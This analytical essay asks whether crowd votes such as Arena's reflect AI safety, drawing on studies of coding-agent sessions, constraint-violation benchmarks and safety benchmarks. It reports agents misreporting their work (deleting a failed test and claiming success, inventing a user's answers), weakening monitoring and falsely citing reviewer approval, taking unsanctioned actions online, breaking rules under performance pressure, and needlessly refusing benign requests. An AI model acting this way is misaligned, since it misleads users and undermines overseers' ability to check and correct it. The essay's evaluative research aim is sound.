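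Direct tests also miss some behaviour. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) deals with tests that judge bias only from the content of a model's answers. Such tests will miss the difference if a model rates people of one nationality but refuses to rate people of another. In one set of answers, hand-checking confirmed 63 refusals, all from Llama 3.1, so leaving refusals out of the scores would affect only that model's results.

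The link between votes and social bias is uncertain. The correlation of −0.81 between Arena ratings and the "entailment and bias" factor is weak evidence that voters penalise unbiased answers, because most of that factor is unrelated to bias. The 65% tie rate on trust, ethics and safety in HUMAINE fits better with the idea that voters usually see no difference.

### Reporting work truthfully

An agent that edits files or runs programs usually ends with a summary of what it did. Users who rely on the summary may not notice that a test failed or never ran.

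*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, looked for such cases in 8,600 real programming sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. It counted an agent as overselling if the agent's report would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supported.

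In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. The judging instructions published with *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describe a more elaborate case. The agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow, and the confused user asked where the answers had come from.

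A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session by comparing the agent's claims with its commands, their output and its recorded reasoning. Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. An honest mistake, such as misreading a log, did not count as severe. While developing the judging instructions, the researchers checked severe cases by hand and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that the behaviour was absent.

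Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions but only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce. The two groups differed in their users, tasks and models, so there is no single rate for coding agents. According to the study, the models should not be compared with each other either, because each worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

Nobody voted on these sessions, but votes would often miss overselling because, by definition, it misleads a user who reads only the agent's messages. A voter who read only those messages would see a report of success. An agent that admits to deleting a test may look worse than one that deletes one without saying so. Even if voters caught every severe case, a rate of 1.8% would lower a 50% win rate to 49.1%, a loss of about 6 points on Arena's scale.

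Some of Arena's agent measures have the same weakness. A false report can earn credit if the user believes it and marks the task as a success. Arena notes that agents that leave part of a job undone sometimes present the result as complete. It calls this "bluffing" and says it is rarer than openly leaving something out, but more consequential.

### Staying within the user's permission

Votes on chat answers say almost nothing about whether a model will respect limits once it has the tools to break them.

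The Transluce study measured one form of this, which it calls monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions and, after rounding, 0% of Transluce's own. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, or reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it.

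Some agents also took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while trying to complete a cybersecurity challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. The challenge shows that highly capable models can still go beyond their instructions, but a single challenge can't establish which company's models are safer.

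Pressure to hit a target can produce similar behaviour. *Frontier AI agents violate ethical constraints 30–50% of time* describes a benchmark of 40 scenarios in which an agent's success depends on a performance indicator. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to break a rule and another that only gives it an incentive to do so. This separates obeying a bad instruction from breaking a rule without being told to. A summary by tiny-automates, *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations*, gives violation rates from 1.3% to 71.4% across 12 models.

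These rates are much higher than Transluce's because the scenarios create temptation on purpose, whereas most real programming sessions contain none. The benchmark is therefore better for finding out what a model will do under pressure, but less useful than real sessions for estimating how often users encounter the problem. The difference between models, from 1.3% to 71.4%, would be decisive for a company giving an agent access to its accounts, but it might not show up in votes on chat answers.

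### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's October 2026 Alignment Index measures the last two behaviours directly by tracking three kinds of failure in real agent sessions. Unauthorised action means doing something the user did not ask for. False attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source. Deceptive completion means claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

Arena argued in its latest funding announcement that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Real sessions largely avoid this problem and include the messy instructions and broken tools that can lead agents to take shortcuts.

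Direct measurements also need a reliable way to detect rare behaviour. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive sessions. Model A deceives users in 1.8% of sessions, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of A's honest sessions. Model B deceives users in only 1.2%, but writes in a way that makes the detector flag 2% of its honest sessions. The detector would flag 2.6% of A's sessions and 3.1% of B's, so the more honest model would rank lower. Testing more sessions would not correct this error, so people need to check an index like this by reading the flagged sessions and a sample of the others.

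Differences in tasks could also distort the ranking. If one model received mostly programming jobs and another mostly research requests, their failure rates would not be comparable. Arena's agent leaderboard assigns models to sessions at random, so they get a similar mix of tasks on average. If the index does the same, users' choice of model for particular jobs can't explain the ranking. This would be a major advantage over the Transluce data for comparing models.

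Even with random assignment, the result may not apply to every workplace. In one week, 17.5% of Arena's agent tasks involved writing code and 10.8% involved research. A model might rank differently in an office that used agents only for bookkeeping. Models that take more steps per session have more opportunities to exceed their instructions, so a rate per session may partly measure how much work they attempt.

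If the roughly 90,000 sessions were divided evenly among the 27 models, each model would have about 3,300. At a failure rate of 1.8%, the margin of error would be about 0.45 percentage points. The index could distinguish a model that fails in 1.8% of sessions from one that fails in 3%, but not from one that fails in 2%, so small differences in rank may mean very little.

OpenAI models took several of the top places in the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's funding. The leaders differ from those on Arena's text leaderboard in November, where two Google models came first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fifteenth, so the two rankings may measure different things. But these few places, from different months and kinds of task, are not enough to calculate a correlation. Even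 with all 27 models, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.6.

Arena also has a financial reason to avoid upsetting the developers it ranks, although its business depends on a reputation for neutrality too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. There is no evidence that this incentive affected the index. Independent researchers could check by applying their own detector to a sample of the sessions.

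### Which safety tests rise with general ability

A high preference score might still be a good sign of safety if safer behaviour came with general ability. Ren and colleagues investigated the relationship between safety and general ability in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the first principal component, and calculated how strongly each of a range of safety benchmarks correlated with that score.

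Scores on many safety benchmarks rose with model capability, including tests of recognising common misconceptions and judging everyday moral situations. A knowledgeable model can pass these tests without behaving any better. Scores on tests of social bias and sycophancy did not show the same rise. More capable models tended to do worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a safer model should know less.

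Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing". Their results come from models that are now old, so they are better evidence of what the benchmarks measure than of how today's models behave.

Later work supports the general picture. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* needed three factors to describe safety benchmarks, which suggests that safety is not a single quality that rises with ability. tiny-automates also reports that better reasoning did not guarantee better conduct in the benchmark of agents under performance pressure.

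Arena ratings correlate strongly with models' average results on ordinary tests, so a high-ranking model will probably also do well on safety tests that mainly require knowledge. Its rank is much weaker evidence that it will resist flattery or ask before deleting a file.

### Newer models that are both safer and better liked

There are signs that developers sometimes improve safety and popularity together, which would weaken the case against votes. For example, newer models can avoid needless refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested how models handled Wikipedia articles on social issues, which generally contain nothing that a model should refuse to discuss. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Voters would probably welcome that change, and it need not make GPT-5 more willing to help with a crime.

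Refusals may also have become less likely to stop users from continuing a conversation. In Kireyev's estimates, a refusal by the original GPT-4 reduced the chance of another message by 17.4 percentage points, while a refusal by GPT-4o on risky prompts reduced it by 2.9 and one by GPT-4.1 mini had no clear effect. Better wording or differences between the people who used each model could explain this.

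Training aimed at a specific fault can also improve behaviour without any apparent loss of helpfulness. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, training raised one model's even-handedness from 82% to 98% and cut its refusals from 4% to none. The study did not test whether users preferred the model before or after this training.

This is a good argument against assuming that making a model safer always loses it votes. It does not show that voters favour safer models, because developers also train and test for safety separately, and a model can improve in both respects when its developer has worked on both.

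Comparing old and new models together can hide a conflict between preference and safety within each generation. Suppose three older models have preference scores of 1300, 1310 and 1320 and pass 62%, 61% and 60% of a set of safety tests. Three newer models score 1500, 1510 and 1520 and pass 92%, 91% and 90%. The correlation between preference and safety across all six is 0.99, but within each generation the model with the highest preference score passes the fewest safety tests. The overall correlation would therefore mislead someone choosing among current models, or a developer using votes to choose between two versions of its next release.
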